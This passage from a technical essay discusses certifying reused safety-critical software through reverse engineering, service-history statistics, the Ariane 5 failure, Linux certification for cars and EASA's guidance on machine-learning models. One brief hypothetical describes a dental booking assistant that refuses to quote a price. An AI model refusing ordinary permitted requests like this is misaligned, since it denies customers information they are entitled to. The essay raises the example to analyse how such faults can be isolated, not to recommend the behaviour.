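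In 2010 the FAA study surveyed people who develop or approve avionics software, and 162 replied. Sixty-three of them had worked on a project that used reverse engineering, and they reported only one such project that never received approval. The true failure rate may be higher, since people whose projects failed had less reason to answer.

In 38% of cases, developers said the approving authority had asked for interpretations, constraints or records beyond those in DO-178B. Among approvers, 18% said they rejected any project containing reverse engineering. Romanski and colleagues advise companies to describe the method in the certification plan, because an authority that discovers it during an audit may withhold approval. Verocel did not do this on the programmable logic project, where it described the change of method only in the final summary.

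The study gives no cost figure for reverse engineering, but it identifies what makes it expensive. High-level requirements are harder to recover than low-level ones because engineers have to work out the whole program's external behavior. Unstable code raises the cost sharply, since each change can force engineers to rewrite and review requirements they had finished. The study recommends stopping to debug such code first. Reverse engineering can still cost less than developing a certified project from scratch. Bingol, Deniz and colleagues (2014), in *Adapting DO-178C processes by implementing a reverse engineering technique*, reported that it got them through certification faster.

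### What the code cannot reveal

The reasons for design choices may be permanently lost. In one of the study's examples, a computer sends one pulse to release a door latch and another to open the door. After engineers replaced the computer with a faster one and the latch with a lighter one, the latch closed again before the door could open. A programmer fixed this by adding a delay that held the latch open for longer, but did not tell the system's designers. The latch's wire then carried current for longer, heated up and created a fire hazard.

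An engineer reading that code later could write an accurate requirement for the delay, but couldn't tell from the code that the delay made up for a lighter latch or that nobody had checked the wiring. The engineer could only label it a derived requirement, meaning one with no higher-level requirement behind it, and send it to the safety engineers, who could assess the delay as if it were new. They couldn't recover the programmer's reasoning, the alternatives the programmer considered, or a review that never took place.

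They can do this much only because the delay is visible in the source code. An engineer can read a program line by line, work out what each line does and ask what it is for. If nobody can answer, the engineer files a problem report about that line. This work is slow, but it ends when every line has either a known purpose or a problem report. Whether anyone can read a model's weights in a comparable way is a separate question.

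## Past use as evidence: service history and the Ariane 5 failure

A company that cannot rebuild a component's records may still know how the component has behaved. Suppose the maker of the fuel computer has lost nearly all the development documents, but 200 cargo aircraft have flown with the software for ten years and nobody has reported a failure. The maker would like to use this service history in place of some of the missing documents.

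Under the FAA's AC 20-115D, a bad service record can delay reuse, but a good one doesn't replace any evidence. Service history can replace evidence under section 12.3 of DO-178C, which includes it among the alternative methods of meeting the standard's objectives.

### What the history has to show

*Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the FAA, sets out what a company has to prove to use service history as evidence. It builds on DO-178B, which defined service history as a contiguous period in which the software runs in a known environment and successive failures are recorded. The handbook's worksheets turn that definition into nearly 90 questions.

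Some of the worksheets' questions concern time. The company must choose a measure of use that suits the function. If the software runs only during landing, the number of landings is a better measure than flight hours, which would overstate its use. The period has to be contiguous so that the company can't leave out a stretch with many errors. Another question is whether the company proposed an acceptable error rate, and a way of calculating it, before it analysed the data. DO-178B sets no minimum number of hours. An RTCA committee discussed minimums that would rise with the software's criticality, but its members couldn't agree on any.

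Service hours count only if the conditions were similar to those of the proposed use. The company has to compare which functions run in the old and new uses, in which operating modes, with what range of inputs, and with what crew training. It must also compare the computers, including their memory, timing, numerical precision and recovery from errors. Ferrell and Ferrell imagine a program with 10,000 copies in service, of which only ten are in uses like the proposed one, so only those ten count toward its service history.

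A difference in conditions can be hard to spot. The Patriot air defence system was designed to shoot down aircraft and run for hours at a time. In the 1991 Gulf War, its operators used it against missiles and left it on for days. Its clock drifted further with every hour, and at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia it failed to intercept a Scud missile. Ferrell and Ferrell think engineers would have struggled to find this problem in advance, because the software matched its specification until the mission changed.

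The failure records need as much scrutiny as the service hours. Users who find a way around a bug often stop reporting it, and some vendors don't log repeat occurrences. Records can also be too coarse. A fuel warning can sound when it shouldn't or stay silent when it should sound, and if the log says only "warning fault", an assessor can't tell which happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, showed that assessors using such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to interpret them cautiously.

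Finally, the service history has to come from the software that the company wants to reuse. If only half the operators installed a patch, the company needs version records to separate the history of the patched software from that of the unpatched software. After a major fix, the company also has to decide whether to start counting service time from zero again, a question DO-178B doesn't settle. Starting again can discard years of evidence, but that evidence comes from the software as it was before the fix.

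### Why full credit is rare

Even a perfect service history cannot provide most kinds of evidence that certification requires. About 60% of DO-178B's objectives concern verification, and a service history can support some of these because years of operation resemble a very long test. It also shows how well the supplier tracks versions and problems. But it provides no direct evidence of how the original developers planned the work, wrote the requirements or checked quality. Committees drew up tables of the objectives a service history could satisfy, but none gained general acceptance.

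In service, some parts of the code also run less often than others. The routines that handle a broken sensor or a corrupted message may not have run once in ten years, though they matter most in an emergency. Ferrell and Ferrell advise companies to look for surviving test records on these routines and to add new tests where the history has gaps.

Besides isolating a doubtful component, a company can filter its inputs or add a monitor to check its outputs, but these additions make the system more complex, which may create new faults. The statistics of rare failures support Ferrell and Ferrell's conclusion that service history works best for simple, less critical systems with plentiful data and little change of use, and that it may not be appropriate for highly critical systems.

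### How much a clean record proves

Assume that a program fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A high rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so a long clean run is evidence against a high rate. An assessor can pick a small probability a, such as 5%, and rule out every rate that would give so clean a run less often than that. The highest rate left satisfies:

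e^(−λT) = a, so λ = −ln(a)/T

The assessor can then claim, with confidence 1 − a, that the failure rate is below −ln(a)/T. For a = 0.05, this means that if the rate were any higher, a failure-free record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the bound is three divided by the number of failure-free hours. A bound of one failure in a billion hours therefore requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years for a single unit. If each of the 200 cargo aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the fuel computer accumulates 6 million hours in ten years. That supports a bound of one failure in 2 million hours, which is 500 times too weak.

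Even the largest fleets haven't flown enough to show that their software meets the required failure rate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. If a single unchanged program had run on all of those flights without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in 20 million flights.

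Some standards require far less operating experience than this arithmetic does. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, note that the railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation, along with at least two years' experience and detailed records of changes, for its two highest safety grades. The standard doesn't explain the figure. At 95% confidence, a million failure-free hours support a bound of three failures per million hours. The highest grade in the general industrial standard IEC 61508 requires a rate below one failure per 100 million hours for functions in continuous use, which would take 300 million failure-free hours to support at the same confidence.

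Butler and Finelli found that testers could handle software that receives inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can get through thousands of days' worth of inputs in minutes. In their one-in-a-billion example, this cuts the expected wait for a failure from over a million years to 1.32 years. But a flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up comparably. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. They point out, however, that the main doubt then shifts to whether the simulator is realistic and can recognise a wrong answer.

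### Adding what was known beforehand

The bound assumes that the assessor knows nothing about the program. In practice the assessor usually knows something, such as who wrote it and how. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates. The assessor then updates the prior as failure-free hours accumulate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, first tried a prior meant to represent ignorance. Under this prior, a program that has run for T hours without failure has a T/(T + t) chance of running another t hours without one. It therefore has an even chance of repeating its record, so it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of running a billion more.

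They then asked what an assessor would need to believe at the start to get a better answer. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. One prior that gives this result puts the chance at 46% before any testing. The 1,000 hours add only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

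Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice could justify such a strong prior. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the expected chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten systems, that is about 92%. Even that figure holds only if the new system resembles the old ones, and there was no accepted way to measure the resemblance.

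They also criticised the aviation standard. In their view, the authorities demanded an extremely low failure probability, found that nobody could demonstrate it, and settled for an inadequate form of certification. Some engineers later used the same calculations to defend the standard, saying it was right not to require the impossible. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that defence in 2011. They argued that an honest statement of low confidence is useful to the people who must decide whether to accept the risk.

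Rushby and colleagues offered a more favourable account of what certification achieves. On their view, the point of all the reviews and trace data is to justify a belief that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. If the probability of that is p, and faulty software fails on any one flight with probability q, then:

chance of n flights without failure = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first doesn't depend on n. If the reviews justify a p of 0.99, the chance of no failure stays above 99% for the life of the fleet, which testing alone could never establish. Flight experience addresses the remaining doubt in stages. The test flights, perhaps 1,000 of them, need only justify the first six months of service with a few aircraft. Experience from those six months then helps justify the next six with a larger fleet.

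This explains why aircraft software can have a good record even though nobody measured its failure rate in advance, but it leaves p without a value. To estimate it, Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives target. The theory also offers little to the fuel computer's maker, because a high p has to come from development records, which the maker has lost.

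Later work quantifies the benefit of prior knowledge. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies and the calculation assumes the worst prior consistent with them. In its example, the maker of a self-driving car wants to show with 95% confidence that the car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers. The classical bound requires 275 million miles without a death.

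Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than the target. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is confidence that the car only just misses the target. The odds in the car's favour are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence needs 19 to 1. The odds must therefore roughly double, which takes 69 million clean miles. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9, and the required distance rises to 476 million miles, well above the classical figure.

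Strong prior evidence therefore cuts the testing by about three quarters, which may determine whether a car company can afford it. It makes little difference in aviation, where a claim of one failure in a billion hours would still take about 755 million hours without a failure on the same assumptions, or 86,000 years for one unit. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent of one another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite studies in which small departures from independence changed the results significantly.

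### Carrying the record to a new use

So far the program and its surroundings have stayed the same, but reuse usually changes one or both. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and now moves to another. Their calculation also applies to a new version of the car in the original city.

If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first, the old miles are enough. At 99% confidence, the company needs 19 million new miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. This is partly because the assessor had direct grounds for thinking the car safe in the first city, but has only a comparison to rely on in the second.

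The worst case also includes the possibility that the car is almost perfect in the first city but not safe enough in the second. The old record cannot rule this out, because such a car would very probably have a clean record in the first city too. Past a certain point, more miles in the first city even increase the number the company needs in the second, because they rule out the other explanations but not this one.

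In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applied the method to a car that had driven through a winter and would now drive in summer. Difficult scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They took this difference to support 90% confidence that summer was no worse. A thousand clean winter scenarios were then worth as much as evidence as about 120 clean summer ones. Added to 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raised confidence from 84% to 90%, and more winter driving would have added little. The target was also modest, at one failure in 1,000 scenarios, and the car's software did not change, as they left software updates for future work.

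All these calculations require someone to provide the confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, because the service history cannot provide it. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's guidance software on Ariane 5 were mistakenly confident of this.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of roughly 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an independent inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

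The software ran in the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's orientation and movement. It sends the results to the main computer, which steers the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup. Their design was practically the same as the Ariane 4 unit's, especially the software.

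Before launch, the unit must align itself by establishing its exact orientation while the rocket stands still. This function has no use after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, however, engineers wanted to be able to stop the countdown in the last few seconds and restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They therefore let the function run for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to regain control of the rocket. The feature proved useful once, in 1989.

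Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The developers kept it anyway so that the two rockets' software would stay the same. The board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, the function kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

The software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a maximum value of 32,767. A larger value causes an error called an exception unless the programmers have added code to deal with it.

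The programmers had foreseen this kind of error and found seven variables whose conversion could cause it. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, partly because they aimed to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity, and partly because they reasoned that those values either had a physical limit or would stay far below the maximum. Partners at several levels of the project agreed to this decision, but the source code didn't explain it, so an engineer reading the code later could have seen that the conversion was unprotected but not why.

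The reasoning held for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different early flight path, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias became too large for the 16-bit integer. The specification required the unit to report any exception and shut down its processor. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed about a twentieth of a second later.

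The main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air pressure tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system about ten seconds before the alignment function would have switched itself off.

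### The backup and the missing tests

The designers had provided two units because they expected random hardware failures. If each unit has a one-in-10,000 chance of such a failure during a flight, and the failures are independent, both fail on about one flight in 100 million. A software fault removes that benefit because two copies of the same program that receive nearly the same inputs will fail together. The chance of losing both is then about the same as the chance of losing one.

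Writing the backup's software separately would have helped, though less than the multiplication suggests. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Butler and Finelli also warn that even a century of testing is unlikely to reveal a shared fault that appears once in 10 million hours.

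One realistic test would have exposed Flight 501's fault, which was not rare. The supplier could have mounted an inertial reference unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for the planned Ariane 5 flight. Nobody did this, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

Engineers also ran simulations of the whole flight, but they replaced the real inertial units with software models. They did this because their equipment couldn't generate test signals precise enough for the real units, and because they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's actual software with the trajectory data from Flight 501, and it failed in the same way.

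### Which assumption failed

The argument failed because the failure rate λ depends on both the software and how often its surroundings produce an input it can't handle. Nothing in the inquiry suggests that the Ariane 4 record was false or incomplete. The bound was calculated correctly, and the failure wasn't one of the 5% of cases that a 95% confidence level allows for.

The horizontal bias stayed within range on Ariane 4, so the rate of this failure was effectively zero. Any normal Ariane 5 flight would have pushed the bias out of range, so the chance of failure was close to one. Suppose the unit had made 1,000 clean flights on Ariane 4. An assessor could have claimed with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than three Ariane 4 flights in 1,000, and that claim would still have been correct after Flight 501. Another 10,000 clean Ariane 4 flights would have tightened the bound but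 provided no evidence about Ariane 5. Zhao and colleagues' old miles likewise could not rule out that a system was almost perfect in its first setting and unsafe in its second.

Ferrell and Ferrell argue that studying either the new operations or the new environment would have revealed the fault. Their worksheets include a check of whether the inputs cover the same range in both uses, and horizontal velocity clearly did not. Their argument seems right, but the check is easier to do after the accident. A rocket has hundreds of measurable quantities, and many of them differed between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. To know that this difference was dangerous, an engineer had to know that a function with no purpose in flight was still running and that it stored a number related to horizontal velocity in 16 bits.

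A failure log would not have contained either fact, because the software had never failed in that way. The board recommended that engineers review all the flight software and identify its assumptions about input values. For the fuel computer, that means finding out which fuel quantities, flow rates and tank layouts the code can handle before anyone counts ten years on cargo aircraft as evidence for using it on another type. The maker would have to get these limits from the code, since the documents that might have listed them are gone.

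## Linux in cars and medical devices: software never developed to a safety standard

Linux, an operating system that runs on phones, servers and factory equipment, never had most of the kinds of development documents that the fuel computer's maker lost. Volunteers and companies around the world have been developing it since 1991, but they never wrote a safety plan or a full set of requirements for it. Its kernel, the core that shares the processor, memory and devices among programs, changes every day.

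Linux is the software case most similar to an openly released AI model. Anyone can download it, modify it and build it into a product that its developers know nothing about. Engineers can read its source code, but the kernel has tens of millions of lines, so few people have read much of it.

### How three standards admit such software

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, uses "software of unknown provenance" more broadly than aviation does. The term includes any generally available software not developed for a medical device, even if good records of its development exist.

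Suppose a company builds an infusion pump with a touchscreen that runs on Linux. The company must identify the Linux version and specify the functions and performance the pump needs from it. It must also check the published faults for any that could lead to harm, and control the risk of other Linux failures, perhaps by having a small separate processor drive the motor and block any dose above a fixed limit. The standard doesn't require the company to produce the records that Linux lacks.

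Even identifying the software takes some work. In *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, Paul Sherwood of the software company Codethink argued that a parts list for Linux needs to include the boot loader, drivers, modules and applications as well as the kernel. The compiler, linker and libraries can also affect the built software. If nobody controls the build environment, so can whatever is on the developers' laptops.

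These rules are old and will stay in force for some time. The IEC, the international body for electrical standards, published IEC 62304 in 2006 and amended it in 2015. Its *Health software* record still lists the second edition as a project. The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, reports that a 2025 draft received almost 1,500 comments and that the new edition may not be published until 2029.

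IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Its 2010 edition offers three routes for existing software:

- **Compliant development.** The developer shows that the software was written to the standard in the first place, which rules Linux out.
- **Proven in use.** The developer relies on service history. Linux has a huge amount, but it comes from many versions and configurations, mostly in uses unlike the proposed one.
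- **Assessment of non-compliant development.** The developer gathers evidence of how people actually built and tested the software, argues that it achieves what the standard intends, and fills the gaps.

OSADL, an association that promotes open-source software in industry, chose the third route for its SIL2LinuxMP project. Mc Guire (2012), in *OSADL SIL2LinuxMP successfully kicked off*, announced a package of data to help companies certify Linux-based systems to SIL 2. OSADL expected to share much of the work because a large part of the argument is the same for any Linux system. Each system would then need its own tests where the evidence fell short.

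Ten years later, Linux still fitted the standards badly. The Linux Foundation's ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) project works on this problem. Osier-Mixon, an ELISA ambassador, wrote in *How can we make Linux functionally safe for automotive?* (2022) that the car standard, ISO 26262, came from a time when a car's computers were separate boxes with predictable outputs, and that it did not provide for complex systems that already existed.

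ISO 26262 already had a clause on qualifying existing software components, clause 12 of Part 8 in the current 2018 edition. In January 2024 ISO added a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8926 (*Road vehicles*, 2024), for existing software not developed to the standard. Under this specification, engineers classify the component and analyse the impact of using it. For Class II components, they must also evaluate the component's suitability and verify how they use it. The component must provide the functions the design needs, and its interfaces and resource use must fit the design. The engineers also determine whether it needs external safety mechanisms to detect and control its failures. They must keep the evidence up to date as part of the car's safety case.

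### What exida certified for Red Hat

Red Hat, a company that sells and supports Linux, announced in 2021 that it would produce a continuously certified version for vehicles. It worked with exida, a certification company, which certified a library of mathematical functions in 2024 and, in January 2025, the arrangements for running safety and non-safety software together. In May 2025 Red Hat announced that its In-Vehicle Operating System had been certified to ISO 26262 at ASIL B.

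ASIL B is the second lowest of the standard's four safety grades, A to D. FOSS Force's *Red Hat In-Vehicle Linux Gets Closer to Go With New Certification* gives brake lights, rear-view cameras and instrument clusters as examples of ASIL B functions.

The certificate covers a "safety element out of context", which means exida assessed the operating system without knowing which car it would go into. Red Hat therefore supplies a list of assumptions of use. The carmaker has to satisfy these assumptions and certify its own system, much as an avionics integrator has to confirm the assumptions behind one of the FAA's reusable components.

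According to Red Hat, the certified part includes memory management, scheduling, file systems, networking, timers and the drivers in the kernel's own source tree. Outside the kernel, it includes a few system services and part of the standard C library. The product ships with many more packages, but safety-critical programs may not use them. The first chip in the safety scope was the Renesas R-Car S4.

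Red Hat also restricts how customers build their systems:

- They must use Red Hat's signed binary packages and may not compile the operating system from source.
- They must build safety-critical programs with Red Hat's qualified compiler and tools.
- They may add only validated packages to the safety partition.
- If they use a partner's driver from outside the kernel's source tree, the partner must certify it to ASIL B or higher.

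Anyone can download AutoSD, the public preview of the same operating system, but it has no certificate. CentOS Automotive SIG's *Introducing Automotive Stream Distribution (AutoSD)* explains that AutoSD contains all the technology, but that only Red Hat's customers receive the safety documents, which impose further limits and tasks.

### Requirements taken from the manual

Red Hat and exida still had to deal with the missing records. CentOS Automotive SIG's *Continuous certification for safety-critical applications* acknowledges that the open-source process behind the code does not comply with any current safety standard. Red Hat extends clause 12 and draws on ISO/PAS 8926, adding its own activities to make up for what that process lacked.

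According to Derek Jones's blog post *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (The Shape of Code, 2025), the central step in Red Hat's certification work was to treat the Linux manual pages, which tell programmers what each function does, as the specification. Red Hat extracted requirements from them and wrote tests. It did not yet appear to have traced the requirements through to the code.

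Jones had not seen manual pages used this way before, but thought that someone with kernel experience could probably extract meaningful requirements from them. Verocel similarly based requirements for the Ada library on the language's reference manual. The Linux pages are a weaker source, because a programmer may write one to describe what existing code does. Code that contains a mistake can then pass a test based on the page, as in the low-fuel warning example.

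Jones also estimated how many tests the job needs. He assumed about 2,000 functions and 10,000 optional behaviours, with one test of correct use and one of incorrect use for each:

(2,000 + 10,000) × 2 = 24,000 test files

This leaves out combinations of options, which he thought would multiply the number of individual tests by at least ten. But Red Hat probably switches off much of the kernel's optional functionality, which would reduce the total.

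exida defends open-source development itself. In Red Hat's January 2025 announcement, exida's Jonathan Moore argued that experts who collaborate openly write better code than a closed team working to impossible deadlines. That may be true of much of the kernel, but it doesn't establish that anyone checked a particular function against what a car needs. exida also helped develop the method it then certified, so its judgement is less independent than that of an assessor who had no part in the method.

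### Keeping a certificate through updates

Security fixes for Linux arrive constantly, but a traditional certificate covers one software configuration on particular hardware. Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux* estimates that certifying a complex automotive operating system takes three to five years, and that even a small configuration change can sometimes take most of a year. A carmaker that learns of a security hole would have to either keep using the certified version that contains it or release the fix without certification.

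Red Hat's approach is to make recertification part of the update process and automate many of the steps. Before the certificate was complete, the CentOS Automotive SIG wrote that Red Hat expected recertification to take a fraction of the usual time. The best test of that forecast is how quickly certified fixes reach cars.

Codethink has a more permissive arrangement for its Linux-based system, CTRL OS. Moore (2025), in *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment*, reported that exida had audited the company's modification process. Later versions that follow this process don't need reassessment; exida checks them during periodic audits instead. The FAA is much stricter with reusable components, which lose that status as soon as anyone modifies them.

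Moore's assessment covered Codethink's process and safety case at SIL 3. He reviewed the test plans but not specific test results, and Codethink still had to submit a final safety case. The permission to modify is therefore based on confidence in Codethink's process.

### Whether a narrow certificate means much

A commenter on Jones's post, who develops parts of a product certified to IEC 61508, called ASIL B Linux "a joke". The commenter had found it hard enough to meet the standard with an application of about 10,000 lines, and asked how Red Hat could have enforced strict coding rules, tested every unit and documented every safety function's interactions in a project as large as Linux. The commenter also recalled an ELISA presentation, three years earlier, that included the question of what would happen if the tests couldn't reach 100% of the code.

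Jones replied that tests could probably reach 95% of the code easily, but that the rest would be very difficult. Some of the remaining code is dead, some runs only in conditions that are hard to reproduce, and some looks as though it could run but nobody knows how. He also thought that any safety-critical kernel would be a small subset of the one people normally use.

A more general objection is that if exida certified selected parts of Linux, in one configuration on one chip, the certificate is weak evidence about the kernel as a whole.

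Defenders of the approach can accept that, because they make the claim supportable by limiting it. In *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, a message to the same mailing list, Ladkin approved of exida certificates that name a specific industrial instrument and exactly which requirements it meets. Codethink claims only four safety features for CTRL OS: scheduling critical processes in real time, detecting when one exceeds its time budget, detecting when one misses a deadline, and terminating processes. A carmaker that needs anything else from CTRL OS has to justify it separately.

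Limiting the claim helps only if the uncertified parts can't disturb the certified ones. Suppose one computer in a car runs both the brake-light control and a music player. Red Hat puts the music player in a container, a partition in which the program can access only the files and devices the system has allocated to it. The kernel also limits how much memory and processor time the container can use. Red Hat's *Pioneering efficient automotive mixed-criticality software design* (2025) describes a demonstration with a program that overloads the processor. The program affects a simulated driver-assistance application when it runs in the safety partition, but not when it runs in the non-safety partition.

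Containers rely on the Linux kernel to isolate programs from each other, but the kernel lacks a safety record. A car's music player and brake-light control both depend on that kernel, and all kernel code normally shares one area of memory. A faulty driver that only the music player uses could therefore overwrite data that the brake-light control needs.

Red Hat removes kernel code the product doesn't need, qualifies the code that safety programs use, and analyses the rest for possible interference. Its engineers send malformed requests to every kernel function that non-safety programs can call, using a build that detects memory errors. They also inject faults to check that the kernel's protections work, and measure delays in safety programs while the non-safety side is under heavy load.

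These tests are good evidence against common kinds of interference, but they can't rule out rare ones. In the "safe Linux" thread, a critic doubted that anyone could measure statistical confidence in something as complex as an operating system. Sherwood replied that he hoped Codethink and others would manage to demonstrate it.

Red Hat's last safeguard is a hardware watchdog, rated ASIL B, outside the operating system. A watchdog is a timer that the software must keep resetting. If the kernel freezes, the resets stop and the watchdog can put the system into a safe state. This works without any knowledge of the kernel's internals, but a basic watchdog detects only missing or badly timed resets. If a memory error changes "brake pedal pressed" to "not pressed" and everything keeps running on time, the watchdog won't detect the error. The carmaker needs a separate check on the value, such as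 a second signal from the pedal that bypasses Linux.

Virtual machines, which give each partition its own operating system, offer stronger separation. Red Hat still recommends them where a carmaker needs hardware-based isolation, although they use more memory and take longer to start. Much of the burden of keeping the machines apart shifts to the hypervisor, a program that can be far smaller than Linux and that its developer can write to a safety standard from the start.

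The dental booking firm could isolate its model in a similar way by letting the assistant propose appointments and having an ordinary program check that each slot is free before booking it. That would prevent double bookings, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from refusing to quote a price, because that fault occurs in the conversation, which the program doesn't check. The firm also can't remove the parts of the model it doesn't need as cleanly as Red Hat leaves out an unused driver, since nobody can say which weights produce the refusal and nothing else.

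## Aviation's proposed rules for reusing trained models

Aviation regulators have started working out what could replace DO-178C's usual records when a component is a trained model. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, and the next issue added objectives for reusing models. The guidance is a preview of future rules and is not binding, but applicants can already use it to prepare for approval.

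### Why DO-178C does not fit

Suppose a company is developing a camera system that outlines the runway on a cockpit display during an approach. One requirement is to find the runway from three kilometres away in light rain. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes the same two obstacles to certifying a neural network for such a system as Dmitriev and colleagues do. Engineers cannot trace the requirement to particular weights, and a single test case, which could be a picture of an empty sky, can give 100% coverage.

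The written requirements are also incomplete. They don't list every feature that identifies a runway, so the training images have to supply the rest. Leaving snow-covered runways out of those images is much like leaving out a requirement, but no requirements document shows the omission.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's substitute is learning assurance, in which the applicant does planned, systematic work to show that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on inputs that were not in its training data, and cope with noise and adverse conditions. EASA's *Concept Paper* Issue 2, published in March 2024, sets this out as numbered objectives. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of proof EASA expects to accept.

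Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, which makes a W.

The applicant first defines the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions the model has to handle. For the runway detector, this might cover distance, approach angle, light, weather and camera blur. The applicant largely decides how detailed the ODD is. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a method that produced a more detailed ODD for a collision avoidance system than others had defined for the same use.

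Objective DA-04 requires the applicant to set quality requirements for the data, including accuracy, labelling, completeness and traceability to their origin. The applicant then divides the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set for the final checks. In safety-related applications, the test set may not share any data point with the other two. That rule alone is weak for video, because consecutive frames count as different data points but are nearly identical. The company would do better to reserve all the footage from some airports for the test set.

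EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each. With ten bands of distance, five of approach angle, four of light and five of weather, the runway detector has 1,000 cells. A collection of 60,000 pictures averages 60 per cell, but the cell for distant runways in fog at night may be empty. For the final check on the trained model, EASA asks for performance results covering all pairs of ODD parameters. If that means every pair of bands, there are only 205 combinations to cover, and a fault that occurs only when distance, fog and darkness combine could go undetected.

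Objective LM-04 requires a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. One formula in the Concept Paper is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex a pattern this type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If d is 1 million, N is 100 million and δ is 5%, the gap could be as large as 0.23. A detector that failed on 1% of its training pictures might then fail on 24% of pictures in service. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

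The alternative is to calculate a bound from the test set, without using the model's complexity. By a standard formula, √[ln(1/δ) / 2n], a test set of n = 20,000 independent pictures gives a gap of less than 0.01 at the same confidence. This works equally well for an inherited model, since the calculation doesn't depend on how the model was trained. But it assumes that the test pictures resemble those the camera will take in service, and it limits only the average error rate.

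Other objectives call for the applicant to test the model's behavior against its requirements (LM-10), under small disturbances such as sensor noise (LM-12), and in adverse conditions (LM-13). The LM-13 tests include inputs from outside the ODD and "adversarial" inputs designed to make the model fail. EASA considers mathematical proof promising for LM-13, but notes that current methods seem to work only around individual inputs.

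Finally, the applicant converts the model into the version that will run on board, which EASA calls the inference model. Under LM-06, the applicant must document any quantisation that may affect behaviour and assess its impact. IMP-06 requires proof that the conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties, and IMP-08 requires the applicant to measure performance again on the test set. These checks are useful for a quantised model, but the applicant has to list the properties first, and it can't list an inherited disposition it doesn't know about.

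### What EASA asks of a reused model

The Concept Paper has three objectives specifically for reuse, and gives no anticipated means of compliance for any of them.

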